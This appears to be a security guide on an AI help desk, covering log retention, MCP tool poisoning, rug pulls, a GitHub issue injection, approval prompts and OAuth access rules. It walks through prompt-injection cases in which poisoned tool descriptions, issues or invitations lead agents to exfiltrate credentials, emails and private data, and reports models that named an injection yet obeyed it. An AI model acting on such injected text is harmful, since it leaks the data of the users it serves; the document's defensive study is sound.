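A service that deletes everything after answering leaves investigators with little evidence. Hugging Face, for example, relied on its logs to work out what an intruder had done. But finding a backdoor's trigger or a hidden instruction requires the model's full context, which is also the most sensitive text the service handles.

The help desk can reduce the conflict by keeping a detailed event log for a long time and the full text for a short time. It already stores each complaint and reply as a ticket, so the long-term log can refer to the ticket instead of copying it. The periods below are reasonable starting points, but the shop would have to adjust them to its legal duties.

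| Record | Contents | Who can read it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Time, ticket number, coded customer number, hash of the model, version of the instructions, identifiers and versions of retrieved records, tool calls and their results | Security team | 12 months |
| Text store | Full context and reply, with passwords and card numbers masked | Two people together, for a named incident | 14 days, or 90 if the model called the refund tool |
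| Incident file | Only the conversations that matter to one investigation | Investigators | Until the case closes |
| Outside monitoring tools | Error codes, speeds and daily totals | Operations staff | According to the contract |

If the help desk handles 2,000 conversations a day, a thief who copies the text store gets about 28,000 of them, plus the older refund cases, instead of a full year's 730,000. If the team discovers an attack after six weeks, it may have lost the exact context of conversations without refunds. It can still rebuild most of that context from the ticket, the version of the instructions and the old versions of the retrieved records, provided the database keeps those versions. Keeping the text longer would make such investigations easier, so a team that usually discovers problems late should extend the retention period.

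The program should create the coded customer number with a secret key, because anyone can reverse a plain hash of an email address by hashing a list of likely addresses. The service should be able to add entries to the event log but not change or delete them, so that an intruder who takes over the service can't erase the evidence. Anyone who uses a model to analyse the logs should treat them as untrusted text, since they may contain the injected instructions under investigation.

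Logs can reveal a prompt's topic even if they contain no text. The event log should leave out the exact size and timing of each streamed message, because the Whisper Leak classifiers used that data. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) examines a related risk in services that choose between several models for each prompt. The choice of model can hint at the topic, so the shop should also restrict access to records of it.

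The team can check the design by sending a complaint from a dummy customer with an invented phone number. It should search for the number in every log, backup and vendor account the next day, and again after the text store's deletion date. At the second search, the number should remain only in the ticket and in any backup not yet due for deletion.

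## Poisoned tool descriptions in the Model Context Protocol

The help desk's team knows that the text in its model's context comes from its own instructions, database and customers. When the shop connects another company's tool, that company also writes part of the context. For example, a courier's parcel-tracking tool comes with a description of when and how to use it, and the model may also follow any other instructions in that description. Many such tools now connect through MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

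### How MCP connects a model to its tools

Without a shared standard, ten AI applications that all use the same ten data sources could need 100 separate connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each source only has to support that standard, which takes 20 implementations. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes this saving as the main reason for MCP.

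MCP involves three kinds of program. The host is the application people use, such as the help desk or a coding assistant. It stores the conversation, calls the model and enforces the security rules. For each connection, the host creates a client, a component that communicates with exactly one server. The server provides the tools and can run on the same machine or at another company.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), part of the official specification, says that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. But the host normally gives the model every server's tool descriptions together, so text from one server can change how the model uses another server's tools.

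A client uses two main requests, `tools/list` to find out what a server offers and `tools/call` to use a tool. This is a shortened version of an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026):

| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `tools/list` request | Client | Asks which tools are available |
| Reply | Server | A tool named `get_weather`, described as "Get current weather information for a location", with one parameter, `location`, described as "City name or zip code" |
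| `tools/call` request | Client | `get_weather`, with `location` set to "New York" |
| Reply | Server | 72°F and partly cloudy in New York |

Between the second and third messages, the model reads the description, decides that the tool fits the user's question and fills in the city.

The server writes three pieces of text that reach the model. The model uses the tool description to choose a tool, the parameter description to fill in the call, and the result to write its answer or plan its next step. All three are ordinary text, so any of them can carry an injected instruction.

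### Instructions hidden in a description

Tool poisoning is prompt injection placed in the text a tool server sends. The security company Invariant Labs named the attack in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a tool that adds two numbers but also has a third parameter for free text. The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files containing credentials and put their contents in that parameter. Cursor, a popular coding application, followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window did not show the parameters in full.

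In a second demonstration, the model did not need to call the malicious tool. That tool's description claimed that a trusted server's email tool had to send all messages to a different address. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The log showed only calls to the trusted tool, so an investigator would have had to inspect the arguments of those calls to notice the attack.

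A dependency scanner would not catch either attack unless someone had already reported the server as malicious. Code review could catch them, but only if the reviewer reads tool descriptions as instructions to the model, and most reviewers would treat them as documentation.

### Testing 12 frameworks and 18 models

Most developers build agents with a framework, a library that passes messages between the tools and the model. Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested whether frameworks protect against poisoned tools. They combined 12 setups (11 frameworks and a direct connection to OpenAI's programming interface) with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 tests.

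In each test, the agent had access to a legitimate server with five tools for handling files and web requests, and to a malicious server with poisoned tools. A folder contained an invented secret. The researchers gave the agent a harmless task and checked which tools it called and whether anything reached a web address that stood in for the attacker's.

The attacks succeeded 2,113 times, and the reported success rate is 22.9%. If all 9,720 tests had counted, the rate would have been 21.7%. The difference arises because 237 tests ended in errors and the researchers skipped another 268, mostly because some frameworks could not run GPT-5.5. That leaves

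9,720 − 237 − 268 = 9,215 valid tests, and 2,113 / 9,215 ≈ 22.9%.

The successes range from a suspicious tool call to a confirmed theft:

| Strongest evidence of success | Tests | Share of successes | Share of valid tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent made a tool call the attacker wanted | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The attacker's address received a request, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
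| The attacker's address received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

Verified theft occurred in 2.8% of valid tests. Real attackers might steal more data, because in 1,067 of the tool calls in the first row, the agent called one of the malicious server's own tools. In the experiment, those tools recorded the call and returned a dummy reply, but a real attacker could have kept any private data in the call. In another 290 cases, the agent read the file with the secret but sent nothing out. The 22.9% figure better measures how often an attacker could steer the agent, and the 2.8% is a lower limit on theft in these tests.

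### Why the choice of model mattered most

Success rates varied enormously between models. The table shows eight of the 18.

| Model | Successes / valid tests | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
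| Mistral Large 3 | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newer models resisted the attacks far better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model called the text a prompt injection and then carried out the instruction anyway.

A low rate can also have causes other than good judgement. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how well the agents completed their tasks without an attack, so a model that is bad at using tools would also look resistant. The scenarios came from published techniques, and some developers may have trained their models on similar attacks. A team shouldn't expect a rate of 0.4% against an attacker who writes new text for a particular model.

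The choice of framework made much less difference. In nine of the 12 setups, including the direct connection without a framework, between 23.4% and 26.1% of attacks succeeded. The researchers read the frameworks' code and found that all 11 pass tool descriptions to the model without checking them.

Two frameworks did better by accident. Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, refuses to load two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, so 250 tests ended before the model received any input. Without those tests, the rate is 123 out of 492, or 25%, about the same as for most other frameworks. AG2's rate was only 4.6% because its tool-execution code rarely completed the outgoing request. The model still generated the harmful call, so a change to that code could remove the protection.

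Other frameworks might also have blocked some of the attacks that reused a tool's name. For five of these frameworks, the researchers merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the malicious version whenever names clashed, because the frameworks' own connectors would have failed or dropped one of the tools.

The smolagents framework did worst, at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, and the researchers suspect that models have learned to resist attacks mainly in the usual tool format.

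The averages also don't show how much the success rate for a single model varied across the nine similar setups. The spread was 36.5 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick, and the median spread for a model was 10.2 points. The framework can therefore matter a good deal for one model, even though no framework is clearly safer overall. The help desk's team should test the exact combination of model and framework it plans to use.

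### Scanning descriptions

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a simple scanner that checks tool descriptions when an application first connects to a server. It looks for instructions for the model to use another tool or a web address, encoded text, and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It flagged 20 of the 45 scenarios and nine of 125 harmless descriptions, a false-alarm rate of 7.2%.

The wording check made all 20 detections. The scanner missed attacks placed outside the description, such as in a tool's result. It also missed attacks written as a company policy or in another language. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned a related tool for a legitimate reason, such as recommending it for text files.

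At that rate, an organization with 40 approved tools would get about three false alarms. Someone could check those in a few minutes, and would only need to do so when a tool is new or has changed, so the scanner is worth running. But it missed more than half of the scenarios, even though nobody had written them to evade it.

### Why the vendors rejected the reports

The researchers sent five reports to four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that protection against changed tools comes from the host reviewing tool calls. LangChain, which received two of the reports, said that its library is meant to pass on MCP information exactly as it arrives and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft, which received a report about its AutoGen framework, pointed out that the attacker must already control the server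 and that AutoGen's documentation treats MCP servers as trusted. The company behind Haystack expects users to vet outside servers as they would any other outside service, but agreed to explain this better in its documentation.

Each of these positions is reasonable on its own. A library that silently edited descriptions would cause confusing faults, and anyone who runs a malicious server on their own machine is already running an attacker's program. The second point doesn't apply to a server run by another company, which can influence the application only through what it sends, and it doesn't help with a server that was harmless when the team approved it but later became malicious.

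The Model Context Protocol specification does not settle who is responsible for checking tool descriptions. The July 2026 version requires clients to treat a tool's annotations (optional notes on its behaviour) as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it sets no such requirement for descriptions. The help desk is its own host, so its team has to add the checks itself.

### Seven finished applications

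Users of a finished application depend on its approval windows and warnings as well as its model. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) reports a November 2025 test of seven applications with four poisoned tools. The tools tried to read private files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link and run a script from the internet.

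| Application | Model | Fully successful attacks | Partly successful | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Cursor | Several, on the default setting | 4 | 0 | 0 |

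Five of the 28 attacks succeeded fully, four of them against Cursor. Five of the seven applications accepted tools without checking their descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their data doesn't show this well, because Cursor used different models from the other applications, where much of the protection came from the model refusing. Shaikh and Montaruli's comparison is stronger because they ran the same models in every framework, although frameworks are not finished applications.

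Four attacks are also very few. In the larger study, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 14.5% of the time on average. At that rate, an application with no protection of its own would still have a 53% chance of resisting all four (0.855⁴ ≈ 0.53). The study does show which applications had visible safeguards. Cline, for example, warned the user about one suspicious tool and explained the danger, but it also ran the script from the internet.

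### Descriptions that change after approval

Even a careful review covers only the text the server sent at the time, because MCP lets a server change its tools at any point. A server should notify clients that have asked for such notices, but a malicious one can skip this and send the new text when the client next requests the tool list. Security researchers call this attack a rug pull.

Microsoft described how this attack could work in guidance from June 2026. A finance team's agent uses an outside server to check suppliers' bank details. After the team has approved the server, a developer at the company that runs it adds an instruction to the tool's description but leaves the tool's name and visible summary alone. The agent is now instructed to attach a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices to each check, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst then asks an ordinary question about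 a supplier, the agent also sends the invoice summary to the server. This breaks no access rule because the analyst is allowed to read the invoices and the team has approved the server.

This scenario is invented. Microsoft says such techniques were used against company agents in 2026 but gives no details of any victim. In April 2026, the security vendor PolicyLayer looked for a publicly named victim of a changed tool description and found none. Victims may not have noticed the attack, but for now the evidence that it works comes mainly from demonstrations.

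Cursor made a related mistake with the configuration files that tell it how to start a server. It asked the user to approve each server once but tied that approval only to the server's name. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), researchers at the security company Check Point, describe how a colleague with access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for the victim to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor ran the new command every time the victim opened the project. Since version 1.3, released in July 2025, Cursor asks for approval again after any change to the entry, even an added space. This protects the start-up command, but it cannot detect a change in the description that a server sends later.

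The host can detect those changes with hashes. When the team approves a tool, the host hashes its complete definition, including the name, the description and every parameter. It rehashes the definition whenever the client fetches the list, and blocks the tool if the hashes differ. Hashing each tool separately is better than hashing the whole list, because a server may show different tools to users with different permissions. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined did this, although Invariant Labs offers a separate scanner, MCP-Scan, that looks for such changes.

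A reviewer should compare the old and new text side by side, as carefully as they would review a change to the shop's own instructions. Microsoft gives similar advice. As with a downloaded model, a matching hash shows only that the definition is the one the team approved. The server can still change what its code does with the data it receives. The team also cannot approve the server's results in advance, because they differ with every call.

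The shop can also write its own description of each approved tool and show the model only that, so the server's description never reaches the model, whether or not it has changed. The shop has to update its version when the courier changes how its tool works, which is manageable for a few tools but tedious for hundreds.

### An attack through an honest server

Neither approach would have stopped an attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025 on the official MCP server of GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The server and its tool descriptions were genuine. The malicious text came from an issue, a problem report that anyone can add to a public project.

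Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) used a test account with several private projects and one public one, a Pac-Man game. An outsider opened an issue on the game asking for more information about its author. The owner then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the request, looked through the private projects and wrote what it found into a proposed change to the public game. Anyone could then see the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and their salary.

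Invariant Labs does not consider this a bug in GitHub's server, because each tool worked as intended. The agent had permission to read the private projects and write to the public one, and the harm came from doing both after reading a stranger's text.

GitHub has since made such attacks harder. In August 2025, it began scanning tool calls that involve public projects for access keys and other secrets (GitHub, 2025). Scanning would not have caught the salary, which has no recognisable format. In December, GitHub described filters for hidden text and a "lockdown mode" that, in public projects, shows the agent only contributions from people allowed to change the code. This mode would have hidden the outsider's issue, but it also hides genuine reports from the public, so a team cannot use it for an agent that sorts those reports.

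### How much approval prompts help

The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Gaire and colleagues describe this safeguard as the main defence against harmful actions by agents, and often the only one. In the GitHub demonstration, Claude Desktop asked users to approve each call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

People who keep the prompts on may not read them closely either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A test in which Anthropic mixed in dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. According to the developer site Hyrax, participants stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier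 stopped 937 (89%). The participants' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier by default. The test was also about dangerous commands in general, not poisoned tools. But one would expect the decline over a session in people who have already approved 50 requests.

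Some approval windows make careful checking very hard. Huang and colleagues found that users of Claude Desktop and Cline had to scroll sideways to see long values in full, so stolen data could be hidden outside the visible area.

Approval works best when requests are rare and show the consequences plainly. At the help desk, staff could approve refunds above 50 euros on a screen that shows the customer, the amount and the reason. Looking up a parcel should not need approval, because staff who see a hundred routine prompts a day would learn to click without reading.

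### Limits on combining tools

Invariant Labs proposes a rule that would have stopped the GitHub attack: an agent may work with only one project per session. After reading the issues in the public game project, the agent could not have opened a private project, whatever instructions the issues contained. The drawback is that the agent also can't copy a fix from one project to another unless the user starts a new session.

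Only the host can enforce such a rule reliably, because only the host has access to the whole conversation. The July 2026 version of MCP also removed sessions from the protocol, and Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that each request is now self-contained. A server that receives a request to read a private project cannot detect that the agent has just read a stranger's issue.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Willison, 2025) identifies the "lethal trifecta" in the GitHub MCP attack: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. A team can label each tool with which of these three it introduces. Once a conversation contains both private data and untrusted text, the program blocks every tool that could send data out, or asks a person for approval before running it.

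An outside server is a special case because it supplies untrusted text and can also be used to steal data. Its operator receives everything in a tool call sent to it. In the invoice scenario and in the tool that added two numbers, the data left in a call to the malicious server itself, so blocking other routes for sending data out would not have helped.

The shop therefore has to control what goes into the call. The courier's tool needs only a parcel number, which the help desk's program can take from the order record instead of letting the model write it. If the courier's server later requests the customer's address or the text of a complaint, the program has no field for it. This is harder with a tool that needs free text, such as a translation service, because any sentence could contain private data. The shop should give such a tool only text that it is willing to share with the company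 that runs it.

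## Access rights in the July 2026 Model Context Protocol

The courier's tool needs only a parcel number. Other tools act on a person's account, so the assistant also needs permission to use that account. Suppose Maria, who works at the help desk, asks the shop's assistant to find a free half hour on Thursday for a call with a customer. Another company hosts her calendar and runs an MCP server at `calendar.example`. The assistant has to have access to Maria's calendar but no one else's, and it should be able to do only what the task requires there. MCP's maintainers revised its rules for such access on 28 July 2026.

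### OAuth instead of a shared password

OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, lets Maria give the assistant access to her calendar without sharing her password. She logs in on a page she already trusts, sees what access the assistant is requesting and approves it. The assistant then receives an access token, a string of characters that lets it use the calendar with stated rights for a limited time. Maria can cancel this access without affecting other programs. If she gave the assistant her password instead, it could do anything she can, and to shut it out she would have to change the password everywhere she uses it.

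MCP uses OAuth 2.1, a draft version of the OAuth standard. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the official specification, divides authorization among three programs. The assistant's MCP client requests access to resources held by the MCP server. An authorization server, which may belong to the same company as the MCP server or a different one, logs the user in and issues the tokens. The rights in a token are called scopes, for example `calendar:read`.

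### One request to the calendar

At first, the client has only the calendar's address, so it sends its request without a token, and the MCP server refuses with status code 401 ("unauthorized"). The refusal normally includes the address of a short document and the scope the client needs. The document names the authorization server, here `login.example`. The client then fetches a second document from `login.example`, which gives the addresses for logging in and collecting tokens.

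The second document also contains the authorization server's identifier, called its issuer. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires the client to discard the document if this issuer differs from the one the client used to look it up. Otherwise `attacker.example` could impersonate `login.example`.

This discovery step adds a risk because the client follows addresses from a server that isn't yet trusted. The help desk's client runs on the shop's own server, so a malicious server could send it to an address inside the shop's network, such as a cloud metadata service like the one the Hugging Face intruder reached. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients refuse private network addresses and unencrypted connections.

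Next, the authorization server has to identify the program requesting access so that it can show Maria which program it is. The client's ID is the web address of a small file on its developer's site. The authorization server fetches the file, checks that the ID inside matches the file's address, and reads the program's name and permitted return addresses.

The client now generates a long random secret and opens the login page in Maria's browser. The login request contains the scope, the address of the calendar's MCP server and a hash of the secret. Maria logs in and approves the request. The authorization server then sends her browser back to the client's return address with a one-time authorization code.

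To exchange the code for a token, the client must send the secret to the authorization server, which hashes it and compares the result with the earlier value. Someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it without the secret. This protection is called PKCE, and a client must stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.

Finally, the client resends the tool call with the token in a header. The MCP server checks the token and returns Thursday's free times. If Maria then asks the assistant to book a slot, the server should reply with status code 403 and name the missing scope, `calendar:write`. The client then asks Maria for approval, a process called step-up authorization.

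The client adds the token to the call, so the model doesn't need to see it. An injected instruction therefore can't make the model reveal the token, but it can still make the model write a call that the client sends with the token attached.

### Tokens at the wrong service

Suppose the courier also relies on `login.example`, so Maria's assistant holds one token for the courier and another for the calendar. A dishonest employee at the courier copies the token that arrives with a parcel lookup and presents it to the calendar. The token is genuine and has not expired, so if the calendar checks nothing else, it may let the employee in as Maria.

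The audience check prevents this. The client must name the intended MCP server when it requests the code and again when it requests the token. The authorization server records that name in the token as its audience, and every MCP server must reject tokens meant for another service. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this binding works only if the authorization server supports it. Without that support, the client can send the name correctly and still get a token without an audience, so a team choosing a login provider should ask about support first.

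A related mistake can happen inside the calendar company. Its MCP server may be a thin layer over an older programming interface, and a developer might forward Maria's token to that interface. The specification forbids this. Forwarding the token may cause the interface's logs to show the wrong source for a request, which makes an incident hard to investigate. It also lets someone with a stolen token use the MCP server as a relay. The MCP server should instead get a separate token for the interface.

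The audience check also exposes the mistake of forwarding a token. A token can't be meant only for the MCP server and also only for the interface behind it, so if both accept the same token, at least one isn't checking the audience properly.

### Codes sent to the wrong authorization server

An assistant may connect to dozens of MCP servers that use different authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of those authorization servers. Suppose Maria connects a new tool whose authorization server is malicious. Its login page immediately forwards her browser to `login.example`, where she sees a familiar page and approves. `login.example` sends a valid code back to the client. The client treats the code as issued by the attacker's server, so it sends the code there to exchange it for a token. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the PKCE secret along with the code.

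This is a mix-up attack, and the July version adds a check against it. Before opening the browser, the client records which issuer it expects. When the code comes back, the client compares that record with the issuer named in the response, and stops if they differ. The two must match exactly, including any final slash, so developers shouldn't normalise the addresses first. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) describe the check in their release candidate announcement as a defence that takes little effort, against an attack that is more common when one client uses many servers.

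The check still has a gap, because the specification only recommends that authorization servers include their name in the response. If the name is missing, the client rejects the response only if the server's metadata indicated that it would be included. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later version.

### The confused deputy

Now suppose the calendar company has no MCP server, and another company offers one that relays requests to the calendar. The relay has registered with the calendar company once and uses a single client ID for all its customers. An attack could then go as follows:

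1. Maria connects her assistant through the relay and approves access on the calendar company's page. The page stores a cookie in her browser so that it doesn't have to ask about the relay again.
2. An attacker registers a program with the relay and gives `attacker.example` as its return address.
3. The attacker sends Maria a link that starts a login for this program, and she clicks it.
4. The calendar company finds the cookie, recognises the relay and skips the consent page.
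5. The relay receives the calendar's code, creates a code of its own and sends that to `attacker.example`.
6. The attacker exchanges the relay's code for a token and uses the calendar as Maria.

The relay is a confused deputy because it acts for someone Maria never approved, using the access she gave it. To prevent this, it must ask Maria to approve each program separately. Before sending her to the calendar company, it must show a page with the program's name, its return address and the rights it wants, and it must record her answer for that program only. The relay must not set the cookie that tracks the login until Maria approves; otherwise an attacker could skip the page with a crafted link.

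### What changed between 2024 and 2026

The protocol's access rules developed quickly. The table combines a history from *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) with the official change list in *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Version | Main changes to access rights |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication |
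| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE for remote servers; automatic registration of clients recommended |
| June 2025 | Documents for finding the authorization server; audience checks |
| November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred to automatic registration |
| July 2026 | Issuer check; client credentials tied to the authorization server that issued them; automatic registration deprecated; sessions removed |

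The audience check was therefore a year old by July 2026. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that the new authorization rules introduce no fundamentally new concepts and apply practices OAuth users have known for years. This helps a team like the help desk's, because an engineer who has secured an ordinary web login already understands most of these practices.

The biggest practical change is in how clients identify themselves. Under Dynamic Client Registration, any program could register automatically with an authorization server by sending a name and a return address. This suited MCP because users often connect to servers that the client's developer has never heard of. But authorization servers ended up with a separate entry for almost every installation of the same program, and they had no good evidence that the names were true. In August 2025, the Model Context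 Protocol maintainers gave the example of a malicious program that calls itself Claude Desktop on the consent page.

A file on the developer's site, called a Client ID Metadata Document, replaces registration. An attacker can still put the name "Claude Desktop" in such a file, but has to host it on a domain that the authorization server can display or block.

Programs on a user's own computer usually receive the authorization code at a local address, so a malicious program on the same computer can give the real program's ID and wait for the code there. The metadata file can't prevent this. Authorization servers must show the user the return address and should warn them if it is local.

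Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client that has an ID the two companies agreed in advance should use it first. The shop should arrange such IDs with its courier and calendar provider so that neither side has to accept unknown programs. A consumer app can't do this with thousands of servers.

### Approval by the company

Asking each employee to approve each server is tedious, and people may connect a private account by mistake. An extension called enterprise-managed authorization, which became stable in June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to sign in to their work accounts. When Maria signs in, the client gets a signed statement about her from the identity provider and exchanges it for a token at the calendar's authorization server. She sees no consent page. The protocol's maintainers list central control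 and a single audit trail among the benefits.

The service being accessed keeps some control. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, still issues its own limited token after checking the company's statement.

The shop could use the extension to connect the calendar for help desk staff but not for warehouse staff. But if an administrator grants too much access, everyone in the group now gets it, and no employee sees a page that might make them question it. The shop should therefore review these group settings as carefully as access to its database.

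### State without sessions

Until July 2026, a remote server could give each client a session ID at the start and use it to store information about the conversation. The client was then tied to one copy of the server, unless all the copies shared a store of sessions. Now any copy can answer any request, which makes large services easier to run. A server that has to keep information between calls, such as a half-finished booking, creates an identifier called a handle. The model passes the handle back as an ordinary argument in the next call.

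Suppose Maria's booking has the handle 1042, and another customer of the calendar company tries 1041 and 1043. If the server looks up bookings by handle alone, it may show that customer someone else's appointment, even though the customer's token is valid. The server must not accept a handle as proof of identity. It should store each booking under both the handle and the user's identity from the checked token, and make handles random so nobody can guess them.

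The handle also passes through the model's context, so it may end up in the help desk's logs. If the server checks ownership, a leaked handle is nearly useless to another customer.

### What remains optional

Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that requires no login can still be a valid MCP server. Remote servers that use authorization "should" conform to the specification, and its many "must" requirements apply only to developers who choose to follow it. The specification also only recommends issuing short-lived tokens and telling the client which scopes it needs. The enterprise extension is optional.

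Local servers, which run on the same machine as the assistant, should take credentials from their environment instead of using this OAuth process. The credential is typically in a setting that the server reads when it starts, and in practice it is often a long-lived key. The user sees no consent page, and the key may work for every part of an account. The server can also access the same files as the user. A developer who connects a local calendar server should therefore create a separate key for it, with read access only and an expiry date if the service allows one.

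### How real servers compare

Zhou and colleagues searched the public internet for remote MCP servers and confirmed 7,973. The survey dates from May 2026, before the revision.

| Access to the server's tools | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

The first row makes the problem look worse than it is, because most of the open servers the researchers examined in a random sample were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who could connect to it could read more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses. Any login requirement would have stopped strangers from reading them, so the exposure did not depend on the details of OAuth.

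Servers that do require a login can still fail to tell users apart. Zhou and colleagues cite research that found MCP servers commonly save one login and reuse it for later calls, whoever makes them. If the calendar server did this, a coworker's request could run with Maria's rights.

The researchers also tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in each. In 114, an anonymous program could register any return address. In 81, the client could leave out PKCE or use a weak form of it, and 72 did not show the user where the authorization code would go.

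These servers are not a fair sample, because Zhou and colleagues chose only servers with automatic registration, where the most common flaw occurs, and had to leave out 316 that were behind strict company access controls. This flaw does no harm by itself, because the attacker still has to get a victim to follow a link and complete the login. It is more dangerous when the consent page hides the return address. PKCE does not prevent the attack in that case, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret.

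A second survey suggests that practice had not improved much by July. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 servers and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. That figure includes servers protected by a fixed key, so the comparable figure from the earlier survey is 69.55%, not 40.55%. The two surveys also used different methods to find servers, and servers without a login are easier to test, so the higher figure doesn't show that security got worse. Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later, which is consistent with many servers being short-lived experiments.

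Neither survey could include servers inside company networks. The averages matter less to a buyer than the one server they plan to use. With the calendar company's permission, the help desk's team can test the calendar server using two dummy accounts. The team should send a request without a token, one with an expired token, one with a token meant for another service, and one from the second account using the first account's handle. The server should refuse all four.

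### How much the new version leaves to developers

*MCP's Auth Hardening*, a blog post from the security vendor Tigera, mainly criticizes the July changes for improving only how a client authenticates to a server. According to the post, the specification still does not cover the agent's identity, the decision on each request, delegation or audit, so developers must handle these themselves.

The removal of sessions seems to support this, because each developer now has to design and protect handles. The Model Context Protocol maintainers reply that servers become simpler to run and that the model can carry a visible handle from one tool to another. The extra security work is also smaller than it first appears, because attackers could steal session IDs under the old version and careful developers already had to tie each ID to a user. But every server may now have several kinds of handle, and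 a developer can forget to protect one of them.

A protocol also probably cannot decide every request. For example, the calendar company may let Maria move her own appointments but not her manager's. MCP can provide reliable information about who is making the request, but the calendar has to apply its own rules to decide whether to allow it.

Tigera's argument about agents is stronger. If Maria's assistant hands the booking to a second agent, the calendar may receive only Maria's name and the assistant's ID, even though the second agent made the decision under different instructions. Zhou and colleagues cite the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, which regards repeated delegation of this kind as an unsolved problem. The July version helps with audits by standardising how programs pass along an identifier that links one user request to all the calls that follow. Investigators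 can use this identifier only if every company involved records it.

The maintainers have promised at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so many clients and servers will continue to support older methods such as automatic registration. A team that doesn't need automatic registration should switch it off now.

### A valid token used for the wrong purpose

Suppose Maria has let the assistant write to her calendar. An outsider sends her an invitation whose description contains an instruction to copy the customer's notes into a new event and invite the outsider to it. The assistant reads the description while looking for free times and follows the instruction. Its request passes every check because the right authorization server issued the token, the calendar is the token's intended audience, the scope covers the action and Maria approved the client.

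Narrower scopes make this harder. With only `calendar:read`, the assistant could not have created the event. But when a client requests an additional scope, it normally requests all the earlier ones again to avoid losing them, so by the end of the day the assistant may still hold write access that Maria granted for one appointment. The team can have the client discard that token once the appointment is booked.

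The surrounding program can also set limits that OAuth cannot express. It could allow only the shop's staff and the customer on the ticket as guests, and fill in the event's text from a template, which would stop the outsider's attack. But an injected instruction to move Thursday's call to Friday would stay within all these limits, and neither the calendar nor the program could distinguish it from a request by Maria.

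## Connector packages that were hijacked or changed unnoticed

The program that limits what Maria's assistant can do also holds her access token and several other credentials. Most of its code comes from packages that strangers wrote, and each package runs with the program's permissions. An attacker who changes one of them gets those permissions without needing a prompt injection or a stolen login.

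### From a security scanner to a model gateway

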